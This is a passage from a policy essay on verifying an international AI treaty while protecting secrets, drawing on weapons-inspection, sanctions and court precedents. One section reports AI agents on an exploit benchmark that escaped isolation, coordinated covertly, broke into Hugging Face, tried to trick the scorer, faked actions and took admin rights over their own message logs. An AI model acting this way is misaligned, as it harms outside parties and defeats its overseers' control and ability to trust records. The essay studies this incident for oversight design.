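The limit on outgoing data could be much tighter at a site that only runs tests. Suppose a test has 500 questions and each answer is 2,000 tokens long, at about four bytes a token. The answers total 4 megabytes, so a limit of 10 megabytes a day would be more than enough. At that rate, stealing one terabyte of weights would take 100,000 days, or about 274 years. A site that served the public could not work under such a limit. If a million customers each received 2,000 tokens a day, the answers alone would total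 8 gigabytes, and a thief who could send out that much each day could take the whole model in 125 days.

These figures slightly overstate the protection. A thief might compress the weights to half a byte each and accept a slightly worse model, which would halve the time. A smaller model would take proportionally less time to steal. The limit also wouldn't stop someone from carrying the file out, since a fingernail-sized memory card can hold a terabyte. The site would need door searches and machines without usable ports, as well as a device on the cable that both the body and the developer had examined.

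The body would have much less reason to hold weights if they stayed inside a secure, closely monitored data centre, an approach Scher and Thiergart consider promising. A treaty could require each developer to keep every declared model for, say, five years and to show on request that the file still matched its commitment. If a new prompting method appeared, the body could repeat its tests at a monitored site. If the developer refused or said it had lost the file, the body could report a breach without having seen the weights. The body could no longer test that model, but this seems less harmful than risking a leak of every developer's weights.

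### The Huawei centre

Britain tried a similar compromise with software. The Chinese telecoms company Huawei supplied equipment to British networks, and the government wanted to know whether it was safe. In November 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where staff examined the source code of Huawei's products. Huawei owned and funded the centre, and the British government sponsored the staff's security clearances.

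Every employee of Huawei's evaluation centre needed the clearance that Britain requires of its intelligence officers, and recruits worked under escort until they had it, typically for six months. Britain and Huawei also both had to accept the building. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019), British security teams judged the new premises secure enough, and Huawei's headquarters approved the site to hold all of the company's source code. The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018 and completed 39 product evaluations that year.

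The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre chaired the Oversight Board, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair. The board published its conclusions every year. In 2019 it said it could provide "only limited assurance" that the long-term security risks were manageable, and it saw no material progress on the problems it had reported the year before. The members agreed the report unanimously and decided that it needed no confidential annex. An organisation can therefore keep its evidence in a locked building and still publish a highly critical conclusion, even with an executive of the company under examination on its board.

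The centre struggled for years to rule out swaps between the source code it reviewed and the code in the equipment. A reviewer who approves source code learns little unless the equipment in the network was built from it. Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems* reports that the centre and Huawei had managed to rebuild only one of four products repeatably from source. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) reports that Huawei met the requirement for eight product builds in 2020. Weights are easier to check because the testers can examine the same file that the company runs, and a hash is enough to compare the two copies.

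Independence was harder to secure. In 2013 a parliamentary committee asked whether people employed by Huawei could judge it fairly. After a review, the government kept them as Huawei employees, mainly because they would otherwise lose full access to the equipment, code and design teams. It relied on annual audits instead. The audit for 2020 found that Huawei had been late in delivering six of the nine pieces of hardware the centre requested that year. The board thought this had done no harm, but a developer that wanted to obstruct a treaty body could delay deliveries in the same way.

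The United States, a third country, then disrupted the arrangement by placing Huawei's British company, including the centre, under trade restrictions in May 2019. The centre moved into a separate company in November 2020 so that it could keep working. By then the British government had advised operators to stop buying some products because it feared that tighter American rules would make them impossible to assess properly. An AI model testing centre that ran on American chips would be exposed to the same pressure.

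The Huawei centre is an encouraging precedent for secure buildings and public findings, but less so for relations between rivals. Huawei accepted the centre because it wanted to sell to British networks, and the British government alone decided who could work there. State A would gain no market access by admitting the body's testers, and State B would want a say in choosing them.

### Does State A's case need the weights?

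State B's allegation is about the number of operations, and a finished model contains no record of that number. The better method is what Scher and Thiergart call "compute accounting". A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, lets others verify the entries, and shows that the chip-hours left unaccounted for are too few for a violation.

At State A's military site, 30,000 chips running for 100 days provide 72 million chip-hours. If State A could verify that 90% of them went to ordinary army work, 7.2 million would remain unexplained. At the rate assumed earlier, that is enough for about 9 × 10^24 operations, a tenth of what State B says is missing but nearly as much as the declared run used. State A would have to account for almost all of the hours to clear itself completely. This accounting doesn't require a copy of any model, though verifying the entries might reveal a lot about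 the army's work.

In this case, verifiers would need weights only if they checked the declared run by repeating a sample of its intervals. Repeating 30 intervals would require a snapshot of the weights for each one, and there is about a 96% chance that at least one would come from the last tenth of the run. That snapshot would be a nearly finished model, which the developer would probably not yet have trained to refuse dangerous requests. Skipping the later intervals would only partly solve this, because a model halfway through training is probably already worth stealing.

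So the repetition should happen in a sealed cluster, preferably in State A, on chips that both sides have examined. Only a "match" or "no match" for each interval would leave the building, 30 bits in all. Afterwards State A would wipe the machines itself and keep the snapshots.

Inspectors might also find a large undeclared weights file at the military site. It would be better to leave the file there than to take it away as proof. Inspectors would compute its hash in front of State A's officers and seal the drive, which would stay at the site until both sides had agreed on a place to test it.

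## Publishing a conclusion while withholding the evidence

After inspecting State A's military site, the compliance body has to announce its conclusion, mostly to people who aren't allowed to see the evidence. The usual solution is to write two versions of the report, a full one for officials with clearance and a summary without the protected details for everyone else. Chemical and nuclear inspectors have long worked this way, and investigators did something similar in August 2026 after AI agents attacked a company.

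### The OPCW's release procedure

In the OPCW's confidentiality policy, "release" means disclosure to anyone outside the organisation and its member governments, so sending a report to every member state doesn't count. For confidential information, the OPCW follows these steps:

1. The Director-General drafts a proposal that addresses the item's classification and the harm its disclosure could do.
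2. Staff rewrite the information in a less sensitive form, leaving out confidential details that the purpose of the release doesn't require.
3. The Director-General obtains written consent from the state that supplied the information or that it concerns.
4. He may attach conditions. The recipient might have to return the material after a fixed period, for example, or see it only on a screen during a meeting.
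5. The Executive Council or the Conference, in which all members sit, decides whether the recipient needs to know and whether the release serves the treaty.

If a state asks for the release of confidential information about itself, no vote is necessary, so publication is easy when that state is the one making the complaint. In the dispute over the training run, though, nearly all the evidence would concern State A, which would have to consent to the publication of evidence of its own breach. Under the policy, a state may not withhold consent to avoid its treaty obligations, but the procedure does not specify who decides whether a state is doing so, or whether the Council may then publish anyway.

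An AI treaty should treat the finding as the compliance body's property. State A could have two weeks to point out protected details in the draft summary, but it would have no say over the conclusion.

The drafters should also fix what every summary must contain. Besides the facts that may never be confidential, a reader would need:

- the question the body tried to answer, and any related question it was not asked
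- the method, including who collected the evidence and who checked it
- the strength of the evidence, on a scale that stays the same from case to case
- what the body withheld, why, and who has been able to read it
- any disagreement among the people who did the work, with the body's answer

### Salisbury

On 4 March 2018, a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, his daughter Yulia and the policeman Nick Bailey in the English city of Salisbury. Sergei Skripal was a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain. Britain blamed Russia and asked the OPCW to check its identification of the chemical.

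The public version, the OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018), is two pages long and mostly describes method. The team checked the victims' identities against photo documents, took blood samples and kept an unbroken record of who held them. It also collected its own samples from contaminated places and took portions of the British samples to compare results. The laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical and found that it was very pure. The summary leaves out the chemical's name and structure, which appear only in the full report. At Britain's request, the OPCW sent that report to all member states and published the summary.

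The OPCW had not investigated who carried out the attack. Britain reached its own conclusion about that, partly from the chemical's purity, which it argued pointed to a highly sophisticated laboratory (UK government, *OPCW Executive Council meeting*). Other governments accepted at least Britain's identification of the chemical. Ireland's, for example, told its parliament that the OPCW had confirmed it (Oireachtas, 2018).

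Russia did not accept the finding. Its foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Moscow had learned confidentially that a Swiss laboratory had found BZ, an incapacitating agent once held by NATO countries. The laboratory could not answer him because its contract with the OPCW required secrecy. "We cannot say or confirm or deny anything", its spokesman told Russian media, according to Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018).

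In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018), Ahmet Üzümcü had to explain that a chemical used to make BZ was in a control sample, which the OPCW's own laboratory had prepared to test the outside laboratories' work. Two laboratories had correctly reported the chemical, and the full report recorded this, so Lavrov's claim seems to have started from a true detail. The public summary did not mention control samples. Mentioning them would have given nothing away, since the laboratories had already finished, and would have made the claim much less convincing.

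More disclosure would probably not have changed Russia's official position, because Russia, as a member, could already read the full report. It might have helped journalists and the public in other countries, who had to choose between a secret Swiss result and a short summary. Even member states do not see the laboratories' analysis reports, which the OPCW withholds to protect the laboratories' identities.

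### Navalny

In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia. Doctors in Omsk gave a working diagnosis of a metabolic disorder. After his transfer to Berlin, Germany announced that tests had found a novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union, and laboratories in France and Sweden confirmed the finding. McLeish gives the chronology in *Use of novichok agents*.

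Germany asked the OPCW for help investigating the poisoning of Alexei Navalny, but limited the OPCW team to collecting blood and urine samples and gave it no other information. The OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2020) reported that Navalny had been exposed to a poison that blocks cholinesterase, an enzyme that nerves need. Traces in his samples resembled two groups of novichoks on the treaty's list of chemicals, but the poison itself was not listed. The OPCW identified those traces only in its classified report.

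The summary persuaded governments already inclined to believe it. The European Union imposed sanctions on six people and one organisation, and in October 2021 a group of 45 states formally questioned Russia. In reply, Russia asked why Germany and the others were hiding the formula from its experts, according to the Arms Control Association's *45 OPCW States Demand Answers About Navalny*. Germany said it had provided "fully sufficient information", according to Meduza's *Germany, UK, France, and Sweden reply to Russia’s questions about Navalny’s poisoning* (2021). In a statement to the OPCW's members, Germany (2021) also said that a Russian hospital had treated Navalny for two days and that Russia had all the evidence it needed to investigate. The Russian Federation (2021) called the replies "bereft of substance". The following March, Germany (2022) complained that Russia had still neither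 offered a plausible explanation nor opened a formal investigation.

Russia had slightly more reason to complain than in the Salisbury case, because Germany asked the OPCW to share only the summary with all members, according to the OPCW's *Case of Mr Alexei Navalny*. But there were good reasons to withhold the details. Publishing the formula could help someone make a nerve agent that the treaty's list does not name, and a poisoner would learn from the traces what a foreign hospital can detect.

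Russia's conduct also suggests that the missing formula was not its real objection. It asked the OPCW to send experts to Russia, and the OPCW agreed on condition that Navalny consented (OPCW, 2020). Russia dropped the request in December 2020. The same month, the investigative group Bellingcat and its partners published evidence that they said linked the poisoning to a unit of Russia's security service, the FSB. They also published a recording in which Navalny, posing as an official, got a member of the unit to discuss the operation. The FSB dismissed the call as a provocation. Evidence that anyone could examine did not change the Russian government's position, so the formula probably would not have either.

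A smaller disclosure did help. In July 2021 the Russian government emphasized an OPCW report's error about the date the team went to Berlin, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Maria Zakharova's comment* (2021). Six days later, Germany asked the OPCW to declassify its own original request for assistance. OPCW (2021) published the request with the related papers, so anyone could check the dates. Those papers could safely have accompanied the summary from the start.

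### Syria and the Douma dispute

In Syria, the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission had to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons, without naming a culprit. In April 2017, about two weeks after an attack on Khan Sheikhun, Director-General Üzümcü announced that results from four laboratories indicated sarin or a similar substance. He called the results "incontrovertible" and promised details later, according to Diplomat Magazine's *OPCW Director-General Shares Incontrovertible Laboratory Results Concluding Exposure to Sarin* (2017). A body should avoid asking for that much trust before it has explained its method. The mission was more cautious in 2020, when it issued two reports on other incidents in which it could not establish whether anyone had used chemicals as a weapon (United Nations, 2020). Publishing inconclusive results gives outsiders some reason to believe a body when it does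 find something.

In June 2018, the members voted to let the OPCW name those responsible as well. A new Investigation and Identification Team published its first report in April 2020, on three attacks around the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The report was far longer than the Salisbury summary. It named the Syrian air force, gave the types of aircraft, their bases and the kinds of bomb, and described the explanations the team had considered and rejected. The team withheld witnesses' identities and claimed only "reasonable grounds to believe", a lower standard than a criminal court's. In 2021 a large majority of the members that voted supported suspending Syria's voting rights. Russia and Bashar al-Assad's government rejected the findings. Syria's position changed after Assad fell in December 2024, when the new government promised to cooperate with the OPCW.

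The dispute over Douma, a town near Damascus where dozens of people died on 7 April 2018, was worse for the organisation. Nine days after the attack, every delegation that spoke at the Executive Council expressed "full confidence" in the mission, according to OPCW (2018). In its final report, published in March 2019, the mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. Two months later, an internal assessment by an OPCW engineer, Ian Henderson, leaked. He had concluded that the two gas cylinders found at the scene had more probably been placed there by hand than dropped from the air. Only the government and its allies had aircraft, so cylinders placed by hand would have suggested that the rebels had staged the attack. WikiLeaks later published an email in which another inspector objected to the editing of an earlier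 draft. The final report mentioned neither man's objections.

The OPCW's next Director-General, Fernando Arias, ordered an inquiry, which concluded in February 2020 that both men had breached confidentiality. Arias said that Henderson had played a minor role and that the other inspector had left before most of the work took place. The inquiry covered the leaks but not the question of who was right about the cylinders. The Investigation and Identification Team addressed that question in January 2023. It found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders, killing 43 people, and explained why it rejected the theory of a staged attack.

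Western governments accepted this conclusion, while Russia and Assad's government did not. Some people with no obvious loyalty to Assad also doubted it, including José Bustani, the OPCW's first head. A fuller report in 2019 might have persuaded some of the doubters. It could have said in one paragraph that a staff engineer disagreed, and explained why the mission preferred the outside experts it had consulted, without revealing any secret. Because the OPCW left this out, the disagreement became public through a leak and looked like something the organisation wanted to hide.

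### Iran in 2011

In November 2011 the IAEA attached a long annex to its quarterly report on Iran, listing evidence of work on a nuclear explosive device. The report had restricted distribution, but copies became public almost at once. The agency had more than a thousand pages of documents from one member state, information from more than ten others, and material from its own inquiries. It judged the information "overall, credible" and concluded that Iran had run a structured programme until the end of 2003 and that some activities might have continued.

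The annex did not reproduce the documents or name the countries that supplied them, but for many of the claims it indicated whether the information came from one state, from several or from the agency's own work. This is an easy way to let readers judge how strong the evidence is without exposing a source. It only works if the suppliers are independent of one another, because three intelligence services that all heard from the same defector would look like three sources.

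The board voted 32 to 2 to express concern. Russia and China voted with the majority, even though Russia had criticised the report. Iran called the evidence fabricated. Robert Kelley, a former IAEA inspector, argued that much of it was old and that the case for a test chamber at the Parchin military site was weak.

Publishing the documents might have answered some of Kelley's points, or proved him right. It would not have satisfied Iran, which also complained that it had to explain papers without receiving copies of them. That complaint was about the rights of the accused rather than publication. The agency's final assessment, in December 2015, was narrower than the worst suspicions. It found a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 that had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies, and no credible sign of relevant work after 2009.

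### The MH17 trial

A missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, killing 298 people. American officials said at once that their satellites had detected the launch. The United States gave Dutch prosecutors a written statement that placed the launch site near the town of Snizhne, in territory held by Russian-backed separatists. Dutch officials with clearance examined the material behind the statement, but the United States declined to give the court the images themselves.

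The court convicted three men in their absence in November 2022 and acquitted a fourth. It could publicly explain its conclusion about the launch site because it had so much other evidence, including intercepted telephone calls, witnesses, and photographs and videos of the missile launcher on the road. The Dutch and Australian governments, among others, accepted the verdict. Russia called it political and had long dismissed much of the open evidence as fake, so the satellite images would probably not have changed its position, but they might have satisfied people who suspected that the United States was hiding something awkward.

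A compliance body that acted on State B's tip would have less open evidence to show, because outsiders can find many more traces of a missile launcher on a public road than of a training run inside a military building.

### The Hugging Face investigations

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether an AI can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents (copies of a model that each carry out a task on their own), but the agents found they could leave messages for one another in a shared system for installing software. Some then got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three reports on the incident followed.

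| Investigator | What it could see | What it published | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 29 July | Records from its own systems | A technical account with lines of code | The agents' reasoning, which OpenAI held |
| OpenAI, 26 August | Its own systems and staff, before and after the attack | 37 pages, nearly all text, with a timeline | The prompt it gave the agents; any code |
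| METR and Redwood Research, 26 August | About 1,300 agents' transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files | 91 pages answering seven agreed questions | Events in training; the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems |

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, compares three reports on the attack. The third, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is closest to what a treaty body would write. For it, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood, an AI safety non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but it could not stop them from describing the investigation's general scope and terms. It let them quote only thirty passages of the agents' raw reasoning, although their private report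 to OpenAI had more than a hundred. They paraphrased others and marked each paraphrase with curly brackets. The first page states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

The extra access changed what the public knew. Late in July, Fortune (2026) described the models as looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' reasoning, and they found that the agents could already produce the answers. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting the answers as legitimately found. Outsiders can check this only against the published quotations and paraphrases.

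Wijk and colleagues reported that on their first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limitations, OpenAI gave them a second set of 1,196, which overlapped with the first and was chosen by a simple rule meant to include every agent that had used the main message board. To test whether this set was complete, they drew 100 messages at random and looked in it for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. A compliance body could test a state's logs the same way, by picking random entries from one record, such as that of the electricity supply, and looking for the matching entries in another.

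Two of the weaknesses that Wijk and colleagues reported would also affect a treaty body. They had far too much material to read, so they relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself taken part in the attack. They saw no sign that these agents had lied to them but could not rule it out. The evidence could also have been altered, because the attacking agents had obtained administrator rights over the message board's servers by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the messages. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that agents had deliberately faked. Wijk and colleagues judged large-scale tampering unlikely. Investigators of a secret military run would face the same risk of tampering if the state under suspicion had kept the logs.

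Nobody seriously disputes who was responsible, since OpenAI itself announced it. Critics have objected to the terms of the investigation. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one reader blamed OpenAI for the terms and asked for investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates air crashes. METR had already argued for wider inquiries that would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

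In this case, more disclosure could have changed minds about why the breach happened and whether it could happen again. OpenAI admitted missing or failing to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). But the outside investigators had no mandate to examine OpenAI's safeguards or training, so the public has only the company's word on those points.

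### Attributing a theft or a hidden run

A finding about who is responsible is harder to support in public than a finding about what happened. In February 2026, five European governments said that laboratories had "conclusively confirmed" a dart-frog toxin in samples from Navalny, who had died in a Russian prison two years earlier. They added that Russia "had the means, motive and opportunity" to poison him, according to Michigan Public (2026). They reported Russia to the OPCW, and Russian officials called the announcement "necro-propaganda", as Meduza's *Scientists in five European countries confirmed that Alexey Navalny was killed* (2026) recounts. Another laboratory could check the toxin finding by testing the same samples, but the claim that Russia poisoned him depends on ruling out every other suspect. An AI body should publish the two kinds of finding separately, each with its own rating,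 so that doubts about who is responsible do not spread to the finding about what happened.

Identifying a computer attacker often takes records from both the attacker's and the victim's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. An internal alert followed on 19 July, and a day later OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and was told they had already been revoked. A government that had carried out the attack would not have been under the same pressure to share information with the victim.

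Suppose a developer in State B claims that a laboratory in State A is running a stolen copy of its model. A cryptographic commitment to the file proves this only if the thief has left the file unchanged. For a better test, the developer can train the model, before any theft, to give odd answers to ten secret questions, and lodge a commitment to the list. If an unrelated model had an independent 1% chance of giving each odd answer, the chance that it would give at least eight of the ten is less than one in 200 trillion.

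The body could publish the score but keep the questions secret, because a thief who knew them could retrain the model to answer differently. The test would probably also distinguish copying from distillation, since a rival who trained an imitation on ordinary questions would be unlikely to have asked the secret ones. But the test only shows where the model came from, not how the laboratory got it. The laboratory might have bought the weights from criminals, or State B might have planted them. The body could reasonably find only that a copy is running in State A, and require State A to explain it and shut it down. It would name a thief only with separate evidence.

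For hidden training, the treaty can make attribution mostly unnecessary. If each state is responsible for every large run on its territory, the body has to show only where the run took place, not whether the army, a contractor or a company ordered it. This rule would not cover a run that State A's army carried out on chips rented in another country, so the treaty would also need to cover runs that a state orders or pays for abroad. To prove that a state was behind such a run, the body would need the cloud provider's customer records.

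### State A's finding in two versions

Suppose State A gave the inspectors all the access they asked for, and they could verify 90% of the chip-hours at the military site. The body would then write something like the following.

| | Public summary | Restricted report, for the cleared panel |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did State A use about 10^26 operations, and not the declared 10^25, partly at a second site? | The same, with the exact dates |
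| Method | Inspectors counted chips and checked logs at the declared site. Two inspectors read records at the second site. State A allowed all the access requested. | The same, with 3,300 chips at the declared site and 30,000 at the second; the types of job in the records; how the inspectors tested the entries |
| Declared site | It could not have performed 10^26 operations. *Established.* | At full speed it could have performed at most 2.9 × 10^25, or 5.7 × 10^25 in 8-bit arithmetic |
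| Second site | The body found no undeclared run, but the records leave room for one somewhat smaller than the declared run. *Reasonable grounds.* | Of 72 million chip-hours, 7.2 million remain unexplained, enough for about 9 × 10^24 operations |
| Withheld, and why | The site's location, equipment and work (military secrecy); detailed logs (commercial secrecy). A cleared panel has read the inspectors' full report. | The location, in an annex for named individuals; the military logs, which never left State A |
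| Dissent | One inspector considers the records too incomplete to support any upper limit. The body disagrees because separate records support them. | The inspector distrusts jobs listed as weather simulation, which can resemble training. The site's electricity use matches the declared jobs. |

The public summary gives the size of the gap only in words. If it put the gap at 9 × 10^24 operations and included the fact that a tenth of the hours were unexplained, anyone could work out that the whole site was capable of 9 × 10^25 operations. Dividing by 3.02 × 10^21 operations per chip would then give about 30,000 chips, a figure the illustrative schedule reserves for the panel. Each summary should therefore go through the same reconstruction test as the fixed list of public facts before publication.

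Neither version mentions State B's engineer, since even a vague reference to "confidential information" could prompt a search for an informer. Named individuals would still know about the tip and could check whether it had influenced the inspectors' judgement. If the tip were the only evidence, the body should say that it could not reach a conclusion.

Each government would quote the finding that suited it: State A that the body had found no undeclared run, and State B that the body could not rule one out. To make selective quotation harder, the body could put both points in one sentence, as the table does, and have a panel member from a third country sign a statement that the summary fairly represents the full report. That member would need the right to refuse and to publish the refusal.

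## What an accused state or company must be allowed to see

State A has a better claim than the public to see the evidence, because a finding against it may lead to sanctions and it can't rebut an allegation it doesn't know. But State A is also the party to which State B is least willing to show its intelligence. Courts and tribunals have faced this conflict in cases about trade, terrorism and war crimes. Some have shown the accused the whole file, and others have withheld the original tip entirely.

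### Letting the accused's lawyers read the file

At the WTO, neither government in a dispute may communicate with the judges in private, so whatever one side submits also goes to the other. In the disputes over subsidies to Airbus and Boeing, this meant each side's lawyers would read the other side's commercial secrets. The panels divided these secrets into two grades and let only approved people read them. Employees of the aircraft makers could not be approved. The more sensitive grade was kept in locked rooms on computers without a network connection. On appeal, governments that had joined as third parties read the less sensitive papers in a reading room at the WTO. The government that supplied a document chose its grade, and the other side could object to the panel.

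A government can refuse to hand over information, but the judges may draw an adverse conclusion from the refusal. In Brazil's WTO case over Canadian aircraft, Canada withheld details of a financing deal because it thought the panel's protection of business secrets was inadequate. The panel drew no adverse conclusion. In 1999 the WTO's Appellate Body did not overturn that decision, but said it might well have drawn such a conclusion itself.

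This arrangement works because the harm would come from a competitor, and the panel can keep Boeing's staff out of the room while letting American government lawyers in. With State B's tip, the harm would come from State A's own government, which could order its lawyer to repeat what the engineer had said. The WTO's method would work much better for evidence from companies, such as a foreign chip supplier's sales records.

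### Enough detail to instruct a defence

After the attacks of September 2001, Britain detained foreign nationals whom it suspected of terrorism but could not deport because they risked torture at home. The judges who heard their appeals read both the open and the secret, or "closed", evidence, but the detainees and their own lawyers saw only the open evidence. Each detainee also had a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who read the closed evidence and argued on his behalf in closed hearings.

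In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that special advocates could help make up for secrecy, provided that the detainee knew enough about the allegations to give them "effective instructions". The detainee didn't need to know the evidence if the allegation was specific. For example, a man accused of attending a training camp at a stated place between stated dates can offer an alibi without knowing who reported seeing him there.

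The judges applied this test to nine of the men. Five lost on this point because they had learned of particular purchases and documents, or of meetings with dates and places. Of the four who won, two knew about money they had moved or raised, but not about the evidence linking it to terrorism. The other two knew little more than that the government accused them of belonging to certain extremist groups.

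The two money cases are the most instructive for an AI treaty. Telling State A that it owns 30,000 chips would be like telling the two men about the money, because State A already admits owning the chips. State A would need to be told what connected the chips to an undeclared training run.

According to the Court of Appeal's guidance in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AHK and Others* (2009), a special advocate takes instructions from the client only before seeing the closed material. In the detention cases, any later contact needed the tribunal's permission. An advocate who read that a suspicious job had run on a certain night could not ask the client what the machines were doing. *Control Orders* (Worthington, 2010) reproduces three special advocates' evidence to a parliamentary committee about the difficulties of their work. In practice, special advocates have also had little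 ability to call their own experts, which would be a serious handicap in an argument over computing logs.

How much the accused must learn depends on what is at stake. The Law Gazette's *Closed material* reports that British judges extended the test to control orders, which restrict a suspect's daily life. But in *Home Office v Tariq* (2011), eight of nine UK Supreme Court judges let the government withhold even a gist, or short summary, of its secret case from an employee claiming discrimination. A treaty could use a similar scale. The body might order another inspection without giving reasons, but it should have to disclose a good deal before suspending a state's vote or recommending a ban on chip sales.

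State A would struggle to find an advocate it trusted who was also acceptable to State B as a reader of its intelligence. If it found one, the ban on later contact would harm State A less than it harmed the detainees, because State A could give the advocate its complete job records in advance. The body could also let the advocate ask about thirty dates when only three mattered, so that the questions would reveal little about the intelligence.

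### Reasons that somebody can substantiate

In October 2001, at the request of the United States, a UN sanctions committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as associated with Al-Qaeda, and the European Union froze his assets. In 2008 the European Commission kept him on the EU's own list, although the committee had given it only a summary of reasons. The EU Court of Justice ruled on that decision in 2013 in *Kadi II*, which is available on BAILII, a free archive of court decisions.

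The judges held that the Commission had to show Kadi the summary, let him reply, and examine his reply carefully and impartially. If he then went to court, the Commission had to substantiate at least one reason sufficient for the listing, but it did not have to produce all the material behind the summary. Kadi did not have to prove his innocence.

People sometimes describe the judgment as forbidding any reliance on secret evidence, but it distinguishes three situations:

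- If nobody gives the judges the evidence, they decide on the disclosed material alone and disregard any reason it can't support.
- If they receive the evidence but see no good reason for hiding it from the accused, the authority must disclose it or do without it.
- If secrecy is justified, they may still weigh the evidence. They can consider giving the accused a summary of it, and must assess how far his inability to comment makes it less convincing.

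The summary given to Kadi contained five reasons. The judges found one too vague because it accused him of owning firms in Albania that funded extremists, but did not identify the firms or the extremists or give dates. The other four were specific enough, but nobody had produced evidence to answer his detailed rebuttals, and one of the four relied on an appointment he had made in 1992. The judges therefore upheld the annulment of the measure against him.

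This goes further than the detention cases by requiring an independent person to test the allegation, since an allegation may be specific enough to answer and still be untrue. It also removes much of a supplier's incentive to refuse, because a supplier that stays silent loses the case.

### An Ombudsperson who reads the intelligence

The UN committee had meanwhile removed Kadi from its own list in 2012, after a review by the Ombudsperson for the ISIL and Al-Qaida sanctions list. The Security Council created this office in 2009. *Non-Judicial Adjudication in International Law* (Lang, 2021) describes it as a non-judicial body that the Council set up grudgingly in response to the European court's first judgment in Kadi's case.

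The Ombudsperson collects information from governments, interviews the person who wants to come off the list and sends the committee a full report with a recommendation. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off unless all fifteen committee members agree to keep it or one of them refers the case to the Security Council. This rule, called reverse consensus, gives the recommendation real force, but each of the five permanent members can still use its veto in the Council.

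In his last report as Ombudsperson, *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson*, Kipfer Fasciati (2021) counted 65 requests granted and 23 denied among the cases completed through the process. These results show that an official without a court's powers can persuade governments to reverse their decisions. They don't show that three listings in four were mistaken, because the Ombudsperson judges a person's situation at the time of the review, and people with weak cases may never apply.

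Petitioners receive only a summary of the Ombudsperson's analysis, but Kipfer Fasciati wanted to give them a redacted copy of the full report. According to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2017), a state with an interest in a case could receive the report itself, with the committee's approval and any necessary redactions, and the committee had approved six of seven recent requests.

The Ombudsperson cannot compel anyone to share intelligence. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Arrangements/Agreements for Access to Confidential/Classified/Sensitive Information* lists 21 states that have agreed on terms for sharing it, and Syria, which was willing to share case by case. The United States, Britain and France are on the list, but Russia and China are not. In the three cases he reported on in late 2021, Ombudsperson Kipfer Fasciati sent 19 requests and received information from 15 states.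 One state that had proposed a listing never answered, and some replies only repeated the published reasons for listing.

The office has also depended on one person. The post stood empty for almost a year after the previous Ombudsperson left in 2017, and every pending case stopped. An AI body should appoint a deputy from the start, because a government that disliked an investigation could otherwise stall it by delaying the next appointment.

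### Leads that never become evidence

The Yugoslavia tribunal needed intelligence that governments would not show to defendants. Its Rule 70 let the prosecutor receive information in confidence and use it only to find other evidence. The prosecutor could not disclose the information or its origin to the defence without the supplier's consent. The prosecutor could use the information itself in court only if the supplier agreed and the accused saw it first. Carnegie and Carson credit such assurances with helping the tribunal to indict Slobodan Milošević.

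The judges gave themselves little power to check how the prosecutor used the rule. In the ICTY's *Decision on the Interpretation and Application of Rule 70* (2002), they decided that they could ask only whether the supplier had in fact provided the information in confidence, and that the prosecutor's word might be enough. But they could still exclude evidence whose use would be unfair. In 2007 they excluded the testimony of Wesley Clark, NATO's commander during the Kosovo war. Under the supplying government's conditions, the defence needed approval before it could question him on new subjects. As the IRMCT's *Restriction of scope of testimony under Rule 70* explains, the request for approval would have shown the government, and through it the witness, what questions were coming. (The IRMCT took over the tribunal's remaining work.)

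According to the IRMCT's *Disclosure under Rule 70*, the defence could also seek permission to promise its own sources the same protection. Under an AI treaty, a country friendly to State A might have intelligence that clears State A, and that country would need the same assurances as State B.

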